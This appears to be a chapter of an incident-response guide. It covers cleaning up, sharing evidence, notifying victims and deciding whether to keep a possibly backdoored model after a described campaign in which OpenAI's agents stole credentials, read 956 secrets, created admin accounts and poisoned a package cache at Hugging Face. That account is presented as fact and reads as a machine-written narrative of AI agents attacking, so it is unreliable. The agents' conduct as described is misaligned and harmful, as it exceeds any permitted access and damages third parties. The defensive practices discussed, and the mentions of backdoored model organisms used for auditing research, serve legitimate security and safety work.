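The team should save evidence before removing anything. The stolen credentials that connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack were among files OpenAI had preserved from an outside storage account.

The team then lists everywhere the artifact could have written, starting from its permissions because logs may be incomplete. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Agents had also created load balancers (which direct network traffic) that could have exposed internal machines to the internet. The team's list is shorter: the two laboratory computers, the intermediate computer, the machine that converted the transcripts, the analysis models' saved sessions, every disc, and any detector trained on the transcripts.

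Next, the team cancels every credential the artifact could have read, even if there is no sign that it used them. On July 19 agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store. Cancelling a forged token achieves little if the forger still has the signing key, so the service must replace the key and stop accepting the old one. The team can't rely on expiry dates, since some tokens that agents obtained on July 9 were valid for a year. People should make these changes from a clean machine, because a compromised one could capture the new passwords.

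Rebuilding a machine is safer than cleaning it, because cleaning works only if someone finds everything malicious. According to KIberblick, ending the program hidden in the Mir2k models crashes Windows, and a scheduled task restarts the program every ten minutes. A fresh installation on a wiped drive removes both the program and the task. Overwriting a solid-state drive can miss areas that the drive has set aside, so the responders encrypt their drives from the start and destroy the keys at the end.

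The team also has to empty caches before the rebuilt machines reconnect. On July 9 an agent made OpenAI's package service store an attacker's container image under the name of a trusted one. A rebuilt machine that requested the trusted image could have received the attacker's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

### Testing whether the clean-up worked

Biology laboratories test their decontamination methods on a known organism. To check an autoclave, which sterilises waste with pressurised steam, staff put a strip of heat-resistant bacterial spores in the middle of a load and run the normal cycle. They then try to grow the spores, and any growth means the cycle failed. The test is valid only if spores from a second strip, kept outside the autoclave, do grow.

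The test also has to be sensitive enough. In 2015 the US military discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for years, in samples the laboratory believed it had killed with radiation. The laboratory's tests had not detected the few spores that survived.

The responders can run a similar test with planted markers. Between the last run and the clean-up, a colleague who won't do the cleaning plants 60 harmless items in the laboratory, such as text files, a user account, a scheduled task, a cached package and an access token that works only on the laboratory's machines. Each item contains a different random string. The colleague confirms that a search finds all 60, then searches again after the clean-up and checks whether the token still works.

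If any marker survives, the team fixes the step that missed it and repeats the test. If none does, then by the rule of three, the procedure would probably miss fewer than 5% of leftovers in similar places. This is much weaker than the biological test, in which a single strip can carry a million spores. Laboratories also choose spores that are harder to kill than almost anything else in the waste, but files have no equivalent. If an agent used a hiding place that nobody listed, the markers would not reveal it.

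### How malware analysts share dangerous files

Malware analysts usually send samples in an encrypted archive with the password "infected". Everyone in the field knows the password, which keeps people from running the sample by accident and mail filters from deleting it. Analysts disable the links in their reports and often add a Traffic Light Protocol label, which ranges from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). They share some samples only with vetted groups and others through public collections such as MalwareBazaar, where anyone can download them.

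Analysts have argued for decades about whether malware samples should be public. Restricting them slows down students and small companies, but criminals can also use open collections. Some of the clearest harm has come from published source code. In 2015 the Turkish researcher Utku Sen published working ransomware for teaching, and criminals adapted it to attack real victims. A year later, Mirai's creator released the code for the program, which took over cameras and routers, and many new versions followed. Source code makes it easy to build new malware, whereas attackers already have a captured program and antivirus products can learn to recognise it. These are individual cases, though, and nobody can count the attacks that open sharing prevented.

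Weights are closer to source code than to a captured program, because anyone who has them can fine-tune them for another purpose. Updating other people's software also does not make the weights generally less capable. Storing the weights in an archive with a well-known password would prevent accidents but not misuse.

Automatic sharing can also spread more than anyone intended. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examines two public Hugging Face repositories where OpenAI's agents stored tools and stolen data during the July attack. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. Hugging Face had sent all the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can still download them. The files include a database credential with no expiry date. The responders should therefore never submit the transcripts to a public scanner.

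### Sharing a description instead of the model

Other people can use a hash to recognise a file, but not to run it. KIberblick identified the malicious copy on Ollama by requesting the model's manifest, which contains the hash, without downloading the model.

A file's hash stops matching after any edit, but detection rules can still match an edited file. A YARA rule, the most common kind, describes text or byte patterns for a scanner to find. Düzgün published YARA rules with the Mir2k findings, and JFrog published two for the fake Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup. The responders can also publish a hash of each tensor, which would still match if someone replaced the template or removed the attached program, but not if they compressed the weights differently.

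| From the rented server | Who can have it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model file and its tensors | Anyone |
| Altered chat template | Anyone, as plain text with links disabled |
| Program attached to the model file | Malware analysts, in an encrypted archive |
| Weights, if nobody has published them | Vetted researchers with a specific test in mind |
| Full transcripts | Investigators who need them, with each victim receiving only the parts about its own systems |

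A backdoor's trigger phrase is riskier to share than a hash. Users who knew the phrase could block it, but others could use it against people who still run the model. Responders should first tell the sites that host the model, then publish the phrase once those sites have removed the model.

### Releasing models trained to misbehave

Many researchers who build misbehaving models have released them. Sheshadri and colleagues published the 56 models in *AuditBench* so that others could test auditing tools on them. Anthropic kept the model from its 2025 auditing game private, but researchers later released a similar one based on Llama 3.3 70B. Turner, Soligo and colleagues released models with as few as half a billion parameters with their paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They put the training data in an encrypted archive to keep out web crawlers, but anyone can open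 it with the password printed in the instructions.

The choice of base model explains much of this pattern. A model made by fine-tuning public weights to flatter its users gives a criminal almost nothing new, and other researchers can use it to check published detection rates. Releasing a modified Claude would also give away Anthropic's commercial weights, so readers can infer little from its absence about how dangerous the behaviour was. Each model needs a separate decision, because a version trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities could be dangerous even if its base were public.

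Released models also need warning labels that survive copying. Volunteers who convert a model to GGUF may not copy its description page, so the warning should be in the model's name and the file's metadata as well.

### What investigators can print

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research quoted more than 100 raw excerpts of agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 excerpts, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so that readers could tell them from direct quotes.

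OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove anything else that was not already public, and its redactions included some figures and part of an agent's name. METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about this, but they would know much less if the redactions were unmarked.

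HiddenLayer could publish without OpenAI's permission because its evidence was publicly accessible. But that evidence covered less than nine hours of a five-day campaign, much of it was encrypted, and it couldn't show why the agents acted as they did. METR accepted restrictions in return for access to the agents' reasoning. Each kind of investigation can expose gaps in the other.

Investigators who have to withhold an excerpt can add a long, secret random number to it and publish a hash of the combined text. Without the number, nobody can identify a short excerpt by hashing likely sentences. If a court later obtains the excerpt and the number, it can confirm that nobody has changed the wording since the hash was published.

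The responders' report can describe the attack and give the number of victims without naming them. It should leave out working passwords and any command sequence that would still succeed elsewhere. Every transcript excerpt should include the canary strings.

### Telling victims, software makers and model hubs

Anyone whose password appears in the material should be told before publication. HiddenLayer reported the credentials it found to the affected party and left them out of its report. Makers of flawed software also need time to fix it. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw in its package service on July 6, the day after finding the break-in.

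A victim can warn people before it knows everything about an attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not yet know which model had attacked it or whether customer data was affected. It still advised users to replace their access tokens, promised to contact affected parties directly, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

Model hubs can quickly remove uploads designed to attack the people who download them. Hugging Face took down the fake Llama model on the day it appeared, and Düzgün's five malicious models within three days of the scan that found them. But even a short delay can matter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a password stealer that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May. It reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker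 News (2026), though someone may have inflated the numbers.

Hugging Face has been less consistent about models that might help users attack someone else. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning its maker had removed its refusals. Similar models from the same account were still available in November, and the company did not answer questions about the difference. Its policy bans models designed for unauthorised access or for writing malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that the person who did it intended either use.

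If the responders confirm that their file came from a public upload, their report to the hub should begin with any evidence that the file harms its users, and should identify the repository, version and hash. They should send the same report to any other hub that hosts a copy.

### Deleting the artifact or keeping it

The World Health Organization's members have faced a similar decision since smallpox was eradicated. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the official stocks of the virus. Governments have repeatedly postponed destroying them, partly because scientists wanted live virus to develop treatments. Destroying the official stocks would not have eliminated all the remaining virus. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland, and two still contained live virus.

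Deleting the responders' copy of the model would prevent anyone from stealing it from them, but would not affect the intruder's copies. Keeping it lets someone repeat the tests if a court questions the findings, or search again for a backdoor when detection methods improve. Storing 5.4 GB costs almost nothing. The greater risk is that the staff who understood the label will leave, and a successor will find the model on an old drive and might run it without knowing that it may contain a backdoor.

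If the hash matches a model that anyone can download, the responders can keep the hash and delete the weights once the legal case is over. The public copy could disappear, so they should first decide whether anyone is likely to need the model again. If the model is unique, they keep one encrypted master copy, give the key to two people and review the decision every year.

The transcripts need a shorter retention limit because they contain victims' personal data, which European law generally forbids keeping for longer than its purpose requires. When the limit is reached, the responders can keep a redacted version and destroy the key to the full set. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, but doesn't affect decrypted copies, so the responders should first use the custody log to find and delete those.
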